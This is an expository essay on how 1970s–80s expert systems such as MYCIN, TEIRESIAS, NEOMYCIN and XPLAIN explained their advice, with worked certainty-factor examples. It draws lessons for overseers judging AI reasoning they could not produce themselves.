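# What Expert System Explanation Research Teaches About Explaining Superhuman Reasoning

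## What did expert systems explain, and to whom?

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge that human experts have supplied, usually as if-then rules. From the mid-1970s, the builders of these programs tried to make them explain their advice, because someone who knew less about the matter had to decide whether to act on it. Patients are in the same position with surgeons, and company directors with their auditors. They can ask for reasons, but reasons help only if the listener can follow them and if they are connected to how the adviser reached the conclusion.

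The problem has since returned in a harder form, with artificial intelligence (AI) models whose reasoning may go beyond anything their supervisors could manage. It was easier for the early builders because their programs' knowledge was in files that people could read, and the experts who supplied it usually worked on the project.

### Rules, goals and certainty factors

The best known expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the system's two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field. The inference engine, which the builders kept free of medical knowledge, applies those rules to a case. Under one rule, for example, MYCIN concluded that an organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it stained gram-negative,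 was rod-shaped and grew in air. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

A much smaller, invented rule base is enough to show how MYCIN's procedure works. Suppose a surveyor supplies four rules for a program that advises householders about a damp wall. The number after each rule indicates how strongly its conditions support its conclusion.

- Rule 1: If the gutter is leaking, then the householder should repair the gutter before repainting (1.0).
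- Rule 2: If water is entering the wall from outside, and the stain starts near the top of the wall, then the gutter is leaking (0.9).
- Rule 3: If the stain grows after rain, then water is entering the wall from outside (0.75).
- Rule 4: If the air in the room is dry, then water is entering the wall from outside (0.5).

MYCIN's engine worked mainly by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back through the rules to the facts that would settle it. Here the goal is to decide whether the householder should repair the gutter before repainting. Rule 1 bears on that, so its condition, the leaking gutter, becomes the new goal. Rule 2 bears on the gutter, and its first condition requires the engine to check for water from outside. Rules 3 and 4 bear on the water, and the engine tries both, since MYCIN gathered all the evidence on a point before moving on. No rule has a conclusion about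 rain or dry air, so the program asks the householder about each. Then it returns to Rule 2 and asks where the stain starts.

MYCIN's questions arose in much the same way, with one refinement. It requested laboratory results at once, but when a clinician would have to infer the answer, such as whether an organism was only a contaminant, it first tried to work it out from the rules. It asked the physician only if the rules could not settle the question.

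The numbers are there because medicine seldom allows a clean deduction. The laboratory usually needed a day or two, or longer, to fully identify an organism, and a very ill patient could not wait. The specialists who supplied MYCIN's first rules also hedged, saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. So the builders attached a certainty factor to most rules and to every conclusion the program reached about a patient. The factor runs from −1, for a hypothesis the evidence has ruled out, to +1, for one that is certain. Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances.

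Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains how the engine calculates certainty factors. When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the engine takes the lowest of their factors. If that is 0.2 or less, the rule fails. Otherwise, the engine multiplies it by the rule's own factor to get the factor of the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y(1 − X), so the second rule closes a fraction Y of the gap between X and certainty, which is 1.

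The damp wall example can now be worked through by hand. The householder is fairly sure that the stain grows after rain and types 8 on a scale that goes up to 10, which the program stores as 0.8. Rule 3 then gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for water from outside. The air is definitely dry, so Rule 4 gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the same conclusion. Combined, they give 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Rule 2 uses the lower of its two conditions, which is 0.8 because the stain certainly starts near the top, and gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a leaking gutter. Rule 1 passes that figure on unchanged, and the program advises repairing the gutter first. These steps are the program's line of reasoning, the route by which it reached its conclusion. If the householder had answered that the stain does not grow after rain, Rule 3 would not have applied and the figure for a leaking gutter would have been 0.45.

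The MYCIN team explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that most of their certainty factors combined the strength of the evidence with how serious a mistake would be, so 0.72 should not be read as a 72 per cent chance. For burned patients, they gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, to make sure that the program considered it when choosing drugs. Under the original formula for combining factors, eight or nine rules in favour of a hypothesis could bring it to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, below the threshold at which the program considered it at all. From about 1977 the team divided the sum of two opposing factors by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values, which keeps that hypothesis above 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed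 that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions for combining them.

None of this did MYCIN much harm in practice. In 1979 two members of the group, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten test cases with the rules' factors rounded to progressively coarser scales. The recommended drugs did not change in any case when six values were left between 0 and 1, and changed in three cases when only 0, 0.5 and 1 were left. The results were stable partly because one drug often covers many organisms. Still, the second decimal place of a certainty factor deserved very little attention from readers. *The Certainty-Factor Model* records that the method became the standard one for rule-based systems.

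### Who wanted reasons, and which ones

A system like this offers two kinds of thing to explain: what is in its rule base, and what it did in a particular case. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, wanted MYCIN to handle questions about both. Their list includes how the system made a decision, why it required a piece of information and why it failed to reach some other conclusion. A physician could interrupt a consultation with the commands WHY and HOW to see the rules at work. Someone using the damp-wall program might ask whether dry air is a sign of anything in general, or why the program never considered a burst pipe. (No rule mentions pipes.)

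*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the MYCIN team, lists five overlapping reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These reasons belong to different people. The team saw its work as engineers helping experts build a system, and it expected the routine users to be other people.

Engineers were the first to get explanations. Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language, to help with debugging. The group realized only later that an English version might be useful to physicians. An engineer looking for a fault wants the complete record, including rules that failed and rules used only for internal housekeeping. For example, if the program diagnoses a gutter problem in a house that has no gutter, an engineer has to find the line that caused the error.

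The expert who supplied the knowledge cares less about housekeeping and more about whether the program applies the rules as an expert would. G. Anthony Gorry of M.I.T., whose 1973 essay greatly influenced the MYCIN group, argued that a program must identify its steps and facts so that the expert can correct them. The surveyor in the example would point out that a stain that stays the same size through a wet winter is evidence against water from outside. None of the four rules treats it that way, so the program merely loses one piece of support and continues towards a diagnosis of the gutter.

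Professionals who take the advice have to answer for it. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do to a patient, whatever the machine recommended, and when the MYCIN team surveyed 200 of them, good explanation ranked as the most important requirement for such a program. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) based his standard for explanations on that responsibility, calling an explanation good to the extent that it enables the user to act on the conclusion or refute it. He also warned that some explanations leave users content with a conclusion without equipping them to refute it. A builder about to charge for a new gutter needs to know what would make the advice wrong for this house, and can't learn that from a tidy account of why it is right.

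Another audience is the layperson, who may use the system or only be affected by its decisions, like a patient or someone refused a loan. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) suggests that lay users might prefer a less accurate explanation that they can understand, while experts might prefer a technical and precise one. It also cites European data protection law, which entitles people affected by an automatic decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". What counts as meaningful depends on who receives it. A refused applicant probably wants to know what to change or how to object, and a list of rules with certainty factors doesn't provide that information.

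Later work on systems that learn from data made the same point. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody can say whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom, and proposed sorting people by their role in relation to the system. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who read the same chart of a model's inputs with equal care but disagree about whether it has explained anything, because they came with different questions. Simplifying the explanation for laypeople and adding detail for engineers will not settle such a disagreement.

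### What the person in charge could have worked out alone

An overseer is a person, with or without tools, who must decide whether to accept a system's conclusion or action. The physician using MYCIN was an overseer, and so is the householder with the damp wall. How much an explanation can help overseers depends a good deal on what they could have done without it.

Some overseers could have produced the reasoning themselves. The surveyor would have asked the householder much the same questions, and can compare each step of the program with her own practice. Other overseers could not have found the answer but can check it once they have it. Someone may be unable to split a very long number into its two prime factors, for example, but can still multiply the factors together and check the product. For some conclusions, the overseer can do neither. A recommendation on how to run a country's pension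 system for the next forty years might depend on thousands of interacting considerations, and a minister who has to sign this month cannot wait to see how it turns out.

Superhuman reasoning is reasoning that the overseer could not have produced and may be unable to check unaided. What counts as superhuman depends on the overseer, so training or a better tool can make a conclusion checkable. The important measure is therefore how much time, effort and skill the overseer needs to find out whether the conclusion is right. Checking a multiplication takes seconds, but checking a long mathematical proof can take a specialist months, even though both are checkable in principle.

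Most expert systems used reasoning that a competent person in the field could have produced, largely because people had written the rules. *Expert (Knowledge-Based) Systems* describes an expert system as either a colleague, with the same knowledge as its user, or an assistant to a user who knows more.

MYCIN's intended users did not fit that description well. The team built the program to stand in for infectious disease specialists when none was available, so the physician using it would often know less than the people who supplied the rules. As evidence of this gap, the team cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, in which a panel of expert physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antibiotics and similar drugs at a 500-bed community hospital. The panel judged 13 per cent of the decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational. Still, a physician had the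 training to follow a rule about gram stains and to notice if it did not suit the patient, and some specialists could have done the whole consultation without the program.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, acquire their knowledge differently. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding correct answers. What it learns is stored as billions of numbers adjusted by training, with no written rules for a person to read. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. For the damp wall, these steps might go from the rain to the outside water to the gutter, and would look much like the run through the four rules. But an expert system's record lists rules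 that the engine applied, whereas a chain of thought is more predicted text. It affects the model's later words, but it need not describe the computation that produces each word. Models have also begun to produce results beyond those of human experts, and there may be no specialist who could have reached such a result alone.

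## Why was a record of the rules not enough?

MYCIN recorded each step of a consultation and explained its advice by translating parts of that record into English, which is called a trace explanation. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Randall Davis, a colleague of Shortliffe's, turned the early debugging command into WHY and added HOW, so that a physician could inspect the whole chain of reasoning, not only the current rule.

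### WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues call the record a history tree. Each point in the tree records a goal that the engine pursued, such as identifying an organism, along with any question the program asked, the rules it tried, and which rules failed and why. Each new goal that arose through backward chaining appears just below the goal it served.

WHY moves up this tree. If a householder typed WHY when the damp-wall program asked about rain, the program would show Rule 3 and the goal it served, finding out whether water was entering from outside. A second WHY would show Rule 2 and the gutter, and a third would show Rule 1 and the decision about repainting. HOW moves down the tree, from a goal or condition to the rules or answers that settled it.

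The English came from templates. MYCIN's builders made all its rules from 60 standard functions, each of which had a phrase with blanks to fill in. For example, given an organism, the attribute "identity", the value *Neisseria* and the number 800, a function for drawing conclusions yields the statement that there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is *Neisseria*. A new rule made from the same functions therefore needed no description of its own. But the explanation program could not read the engine's code, so programmers wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built into it the necessary information about how the engine worked.

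In one of the team's examples, after 14 questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. Since that word could mean several things, MYCIN first states the question it will answer, which is why it is important to know where the patient caught the infection. It then answers that this will help determine the organism's category. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 37 adds strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The same rule gives weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which MYCIN mentions last because it has no bearing on the current goal.

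The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it displays Rule 3, which compares the organism with the known members of its category. The physician then moves back down by asking HOW MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative. Rule 27 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, so MYCIN had accepted facultative. Finally, the physician asks HOW about the gram stain, and MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. This reply is among the most useful in the exchange, because a physician who had misread the slide would now know where the mistake had entered.

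### Finding a missing rule

Davis built these commands into TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN's knowledge base without a programmer. *Explanation* (1980), a draft book chapter about TEIRESIAS, ranks accuracy above every other design aim, including ease of understanding. The builders were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. They resisted because an expert looking for a fault needs to see those parts too.

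*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) shows how such a search went, using a fault Davis had created by deleting a rule. MYCIN attributes a bloodstream infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert objects to the *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative facultative rod of unknown category. The expert accepts the rule but says MYCIN should have determined the category, because the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

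TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that each one failed. One applied only to infections caught in hospital, and this patient had caught his elsewhere. The expert finds both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied. A rule must therefore be missing, so he types one in: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. With the category known, the rule that suggested *Pseudomonas* no longer applies. Davis points out that the search had greatly narrowed the question. The expert only had to supply one rule with a given conclusion that would apply to this patient, rather than explain blood infections in general.

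A full trace could be tedious, even though ordinary users did not see the rules that had failed. For example, one rule concludes that an organism that is gram-positive and rod-shaped belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. To let users skip such steps, TEIRESIAS measured the size of each step in the chain as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it adds nothing to the distance. A rule with a factor of 0.5 adds more than one with 0.9. The program scaled the distance from the current question to the top goal to 10, so a user who typed WHY 4 got about two-fifths of the chain, by this measure, in one answer. According to the chapter, the measure has no formal basis. It also took no account of the user's knowledge, so two rules with equal factors counted as equally informative even if the user already knew one of them.

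When MYCIN chose drugs, it tried to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible, but TEIRESIAS could not explain the LISP code that did much of this calculation.

The chapter illustrates another kind of gap with a naive user who has just read a rule about *Pseudomonas* and hospital infections. The user wants to know why it is *true* that such an organism, in a hospital, is likely to be *Pseudomonas*. The reason is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but the knowledge base did not contain this fact. Any program must eventually stop answering repeated "why" questions, but the chapter acknowledges that MYCIN could not answer even the first one of this kind.

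### The tetracycline rule

Clancey found the same gap when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. He had built GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students, and expected to reuse the explanation commands largely unchanged, but he was surprised by how little they could help a student.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, illustrates the problem with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that the rule already bothered him in April 1975, when he wrote an essay asking why it was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

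He lacked the middle of a causal chain. When a young child takes tetracycline, a chemical process called chelation deposits the drug in the growing bones, and the child's permanent teeth turn black. People don't want this change, so the physician should use a different drug. MYCIN had only the two ends of this chain, the child's age and the ban. Typing WHY repeatedly would not have helped, because each WHY moves up to the next goal, in this case from the child's age to the choice of a drug. The chelation and the teeth were never goals. They belong to a justification, which explains why a rule is sound rather than reporting that the program used it.

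A physician who knows that children shouldn't be given tetracycline because it stains their teeth also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child and no other drug will work, stained teeth are acceptable. A physician who knows only the rule can't see this. Clancey gives another example. Patients normally picked up the organism that causes *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Joaquin Valley, but some people in the San Francisco Bay Area got the disease without going there, because unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. A rule based on visits to the valley fails here, but an expert who knows that patients have to come into contact with the organism can work out what happened.

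Clancey doubted that the experts had these steps in mind when they dictated the rules. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not describing steps they consciously took. The steps between the child's age and the ban are the same for every patient, so nobody needs to go through them each time. On this account, the justification was missing from MYCIN's trace because it was not part of the experts' everyday reasoning.

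The tetracycline chain can continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied long before that. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with a pattern they already know, such as a drug's unwanted effects on the body. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this story. Clancey still thought it was a useful memory aid, and it probably is, but a student who believed it would have learned a correct rule and a false reason for it.

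### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which he called support, structure and strategy. Explaining one of MYCIN's meningitis rules requires all three. The rule applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

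Support is the justification for the rule. In this case, steroids weaken the immune system, so organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. To show that a program could use such knowledge, Clancey wrote one that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. An organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that an alcoholic patient can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which gives organisms a way into the body, and is also less able to resist infection.

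Structure is the classification that connects the rule to other rules. Taking steroids is one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, along with pregnancy and a low white cell count. The three organisms belong to a family of unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. An expert would think of these groupings straight away, but MYCIN's knowledge base contained almost none of them. For example, it did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

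Strategy is the plan that puts goals in order. A physician asks about steroids because anything that weakens a patient's defences widens the range of possible causes, and it is wise to check for this before settling on a common cause. The same plan would work for other diseases.

MYCIN did follow a strategy of sorts, hidden in the order in which the rule authors had listed each rule's conditions. Clancey takes the rule about alcoholism as his example. Its conditions come in this order:

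1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of the five conditions doesn't affect the rule's conclusions, since all five have to be true, but it does affect the consultation. The engine checks the conditions from top to bottom, and each check can set off a search or a question. The program therefore establishes that the patient has meningitis before it determines what kind, as a physician would. The age condition is there to keep the program from asking whether a six-year-old drinks alcohol. If it came last, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but the program would already have asked that absurd question.

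In the trace, all of this appeared as a list of five conditions. A student couldn't tell which were medical evidence, which established the context and which one prevented a pointless question. The order of the rules was a worse problem, because it had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had typed them in. If it asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543), that was only because Rule 535 had been entered first. Other parts of a consultation's order did reflect medical judgement, but a student couldn't tell from the trace which parts those were.

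Clancey considered rewriting the rules to include the causal steps, but thought this would make the program worse at diagnosis. A physician usually can't observe how an organism got into the body and has to infer it from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to confirm each step would often get stuck. In his view, experts use looser associations to find a diagnosis, and causal stories to check that it fits or to make sense of an odd finding. He therefore favored keeping support knowledge beside the rules, even though that meant storing some things twice. Structure and strategy, by contrast, could be taken out of the rules and stated separately.

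### What NEOMYCIN could explain

Clancey and Reed Letsinger did this in NEOMYCIN, a rebuilt version of MYCIN for diagnosing meningitis and similar diseases. Its strategy consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which are rules about what to do next. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (1983), Hasling, Clancey and Rennels count 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine.

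Davis had already used metarules in MYCIN, but his were about particular diseases. One of them applied to pelvic abscesses and gave moderate evidence for trying rules about the Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. The metarule does not include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN's metarules are more general. Under one of them, if the current hypothesis has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. The program then looks up which causes are labeled "unusual" for that hypothesis. The plan and the medical facts are therefore kept separate, and either can be explained without the other.

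MYCIN and NEOMYCIN give different kinds of answers to WHY. When MYCIN asks whether a patient with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea lives in a crowded environment, it answers WHY with a rule. If the patient has bacterial meningitis and certain other conditions hold, crowding is weak evidence (0.2) for one species of bacterium. When NEOMYCIN asks whether she has been in hospital recently, it answers WHY by explaining that it is looking generally into her medical history to round out its information, and that there are still general questions that could help with the diagnosis. A student could apply that reason to other patients, whatever the disease.

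NEOMYCIN could also give the same reason in concrete or abstract terms. In one example, it asks how severe Mary's headache is. If the user types WHY, it answers that it is trying to characterise the information it has just obtained, and that severity is a characteristic feature of headaches. If the user types ABSTRACT, the answer omits the headache and gives only the principle that a new finding should be described in more detail. Typing WHY again gives the larger task, which is to consider any recent finding thoroughly. Typing HOW lists what the program has done towards a task, what it is doing now and what it will do next.

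These answers still came from a record. NEOMYCIN saved each task and each metarule that succeeded, with the hypothesis or finding it was working on, and filled in templates much as MYCIN did. For WHY, it cited the condition that had caused a metarule to apply, and for HOW, the action the metarule had taken. A trace can therefore explain strategy if the builders have written the strategy in a form that the engine uses. If they leave some of it in ordinary program code, the explanations will have gaps. Hasling and her colleagues ran into this problem with two low-level functions inherited from MYCIN, which they later had to turn into tasks and metarules.

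In trials reported by Hasling and colleagues, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate NEOMYCIN's explanations of strategy. NEOMYCIN also could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order, or why any of them was a good idea. Clancey compared several expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none of them represented the causal or statistical knowledge that justified its rules. The blackened teeth were therefore still unexplained. One aim of XPLAIN, a program that used the principles of its field to justify its advice, was to fill that gap.

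### Faithful and still unclear

MYCIN's explanations had a good deal of fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the knowledge and reasoning that produced the conclusion. Hasling and colleagues write that MYCIN's explanation mechanism "accurately portrays what the system is doing", just before they list the things it cannot explain. The builders knew that the explanations left some things out, such as the drug calculations, but when MYCIN cited the tetracycline rule, it had used that rule. The student had trouble understanding why anyone should follow the rule, and a more exact record of the program's steps would not have helped.

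The same record was valuable to engineers and experts, as the search for the missing rule shows. They already knew the medicine, or could ask someone who did, and wanted to find out what the program had done. Yet finding a rule is easier than changing it safely. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the 1983 chapter, reports that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify. One rule about the protein in a patient's spinal fluid contains 18 certainty factors spread over five ranges. The expert summarized it as low protein suggesting a virus and high protein suggesting bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Without that summary, a newcomer would have little idea which of the 18 numbers mattered. Even Clancey's group, working in the same laboratory, needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to untangle them for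 NEOMYCIN.

The plain rules did have advantages. Clancey credits their simplicity with letting the team build and test MYCIN quickly when people knew little about how to make expert systems, and he points out that the program worked well. Asking experts to classify their knowledge as they supplied it would have added to their burden. Clancey's case against the rules comes from studying them closely and trying to teach with them. That is enough to show what the knowledge base lacked, since anyone can look for the chelation and see that it isn't there. But he didn't compare students who had justifications with students who did not, so his case doesn't show how much people would have gained from having them.

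Ten years later, Clancey still thought the division into structure, strategy and support held up. But he regretted calling strategic knowledge "domain-independent" when he meant only that it was general, because the term had led some readers to dismiss the idea. He had also changed his mind about support knowledge, which in the early 1980s he had treated as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he saw it as a design rationale, the case people make for a rule when they look back at how they built and used it. As circumstances change, they can make any number of such cases, for or against a rule.

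The tetracycline rule shows what he meant. Every step in the causal chain from the drug to blackened teeth can be true, and the rule can still be wrong for a particular child. The chain explains which harm the rule's writers wanted to avoid, but they also had to judge how bad that harm is compared with the alternatives, and another physician may judge differently. A justification like this helps people criticise and improve a rule, but it does not prove the rule correct. Clancey now wanted it to include what had been wrong with the previous version.

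He also said that if he had thought this way in 1975, then before building GUIDON he would have given MYCIN to medical students with some cases that it handled well. He would then have sent them to the clinic to find new cases that it could not handle, and asked them to explain why it failed.

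## What else must a system know to justify its advice?

MYCIN could apply the tetracycline rule without knowing anything about bones or teeth. William Swartout found a similar gap in a program that advised physicians on doses of a heart drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he points out that a cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder, though whoever wrote the recipe presumably knew. The heart program's programmers also had reasons for each step, but they left them out of the code because it ran well without them. Swartout solved this by having a second program write the advisory program and record the reasons for each step.

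### The digitalis problem

Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. A helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. Too little potassium or too much calcium in the blood increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis increases automaticity too, and the combination can cause ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Patients with either condition should therefore get less digitalis.

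The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had built at M.I.T., made these reductions. Swartout had already given it MYCIN-style explanations, translated from its code and its record of the consultation. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reproduces one about a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. In it, the program reports adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another and setting the "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this is bookkeeping, and a physician has to guess from the last item that the dose is going down.

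In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him their questions aloud. The trials were informal, and he did not analyse them statistically. Some users asked how the program had calculated a figure, which a translation of the code can answer. Others wanted reasons, such as why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Some users didn't understand the program's questions. When it asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one user wondered whether "stable" included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. Swartout designed his new system, XPLAIN, to answer the requests for reasons.

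### How XPLAIN derived a program

XPLAIN needs two bodies of knowledge from its developer. One is the domain model, which contains facts about the field, mostly as arrows from causes to effects. For example, arrows lead from low potassium, high calcium and increased digitalis to increased automaticity, and from there to ventricular fibrillation, which the model marks as dangerous. These facts describe what happens in the body, but not what to do about it. Swartout compares them to what medical students learn in their first two years.

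The domain principles cover what to do. Each has a goal, a method for reaching it and, in many cases, a rationale, which is a pattern to look for in the domain model. A simplified version of one principle reads as follows:

- **Goal:** Anticipate drug toxicity.
- **Rationale:** Look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Method:** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep the dose as it is.

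The principle mentions neither digitalis nor potassium, so a developer could reuse it for another drug by supplying a different domain model.

An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, combines the two. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. For that goal, it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for everything that fits the rationale. High calcium and low potassium both fit because each leads through automaticity to fibrillation, as digitalis does. The Writer fills in the method once for each finding, producing one instruction to reduce the dose if calcium is high and another to reduce it if potassium is low. Each instruction contains further goals, such as finding the calcium level, which the Writer breaks down in turn until it reaches built-in operations like multiplication.

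The two instructions don't specify what to do for a patient with both problems. The Writer treats this as another goal, with its own principle, which lets it apply both reductions, one after the other, only if the domain model shows that neither finding causes the other and that having both is worse than having one. Otherwise the program might reduce the dose twice for a single problem. The principle also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In Swartout's example, high calcium reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the factor for low potassium were also 0.8, a patient with both problems would get 0.16.

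As it works, the Writer saves a tree that Swartout calls the refinement structure. The tree links every instruction in the finished program to the goal it serves, the principle that produced it and the facts that matched the rationale. XPLAIN's justifications come from this tree. When the program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and takes its first sentence from the goal above that step, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then translates the rationale with the matching facts filled in, explaining that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. The last sentence gives the instruction to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer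 that draws the parallel with potassium. Developers can also label the bookkeeping steps so that only programmers see them.

Writing down the reasons exposed a mistake in the old program, which had treated myxedema as something that, like high calcium, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the domain model, its effect did not add to the others in the way the principle required. He and his colleagues checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves. The old explanation, with its factor of 0.67, had accurately described a badly designed step, and nothing in it would have alerted a physician to the problem.

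XPLAIN's justifications still had gaps. The domain model contained no numbers, so XPLAIN prompted the developer for any the program needed. The old program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10, while the example from the new one uses 0.8 and a threshold of 11. The causal arrows explain why the dose should be reduced, but not why it should be reduced by this much. XPLAIN also could not explain the checks the Writer made before combining two reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects are additive is a medical question. He had also rebuilt only part of the old program, leaving out, for example, the routines for judging whether the drug was helping.

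### Explanation as a conversation

The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California developed these ideas further. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, criticises ordinary expert systems for mixing different kinds of knowledge in the same rules, keeping no design record and giving explanations that users can't follow up.

The project's main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Common Lisp programs, such as replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETQ works only with simple variables, while SETF also works with other storage locations, such as one half of a pair. An ordinary expert system would just have a rule for this replacement. Here, the program writer derives it from the goal of making the user's program easier to maintain. It has a general plan for applying changes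 that improve maintainability, but no plan for doing that directly, so it restates the goal using definitions from its knowledge base. It first separates changes that it can check in a single expression from those that involve several places in the program. It then uses a definition that describes a change that improves maintainability as one that substitutes a more general command. This lets it list the particular changes that qualify, including SETQ to SETF. It records each restatement as it goes.

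XPLAIN could not restate goals in this way, and it did not deal with users' confusion about terms. The new system could explain its terms with the same definitions used to derive its advice. Paris concedes that some programmers may disagree that this replacement makes a program easier to maintain. Those programmers are still better off with the reason than with the rule alone, because they can see exactly which claim they reject.

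A system that has recorded its reasons must still choose which ones to give a particular person. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, argued that explaining requires a dialogue, and their system planned its text much as the Writer planned a program. It started with a goal for the listener, such as getting the user to want to replace SETQ, and chose from a library of strategies for achieving it. In Paris's example, one strategy for persuading people is to show that the action serves a goal they already have. The system finds six goals that the replacement serves, ranging from applying this particular change to improving the program in general. It chooses maintainability, the most specific of the six that it has reason to think the user shares.

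The system also saves the plan behind each explanation. Suppose it has just told the user that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain, and that replacing SETQ with SETF does this. The user asks "Why?" MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it wanted to make the program easier to maintain, but most people would be asking why this replacement helps. The system can choose that meaning because it has a record of what it last told the user, and it answers with the definition about more general commands. The user then asks what a generalised variable is, gets a definition and replies "Huh?" The saved plan shows that the system was trying to explain the term by defining it, so it tries examples instead.

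*Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) describes a system that let users ask follow-up questions by pointing to the part of an explanation they wanted clarified. This avoided much of the difficulty of interpreting questions in English, but the system still needed its saved plan to know what the selected part was meant to do.

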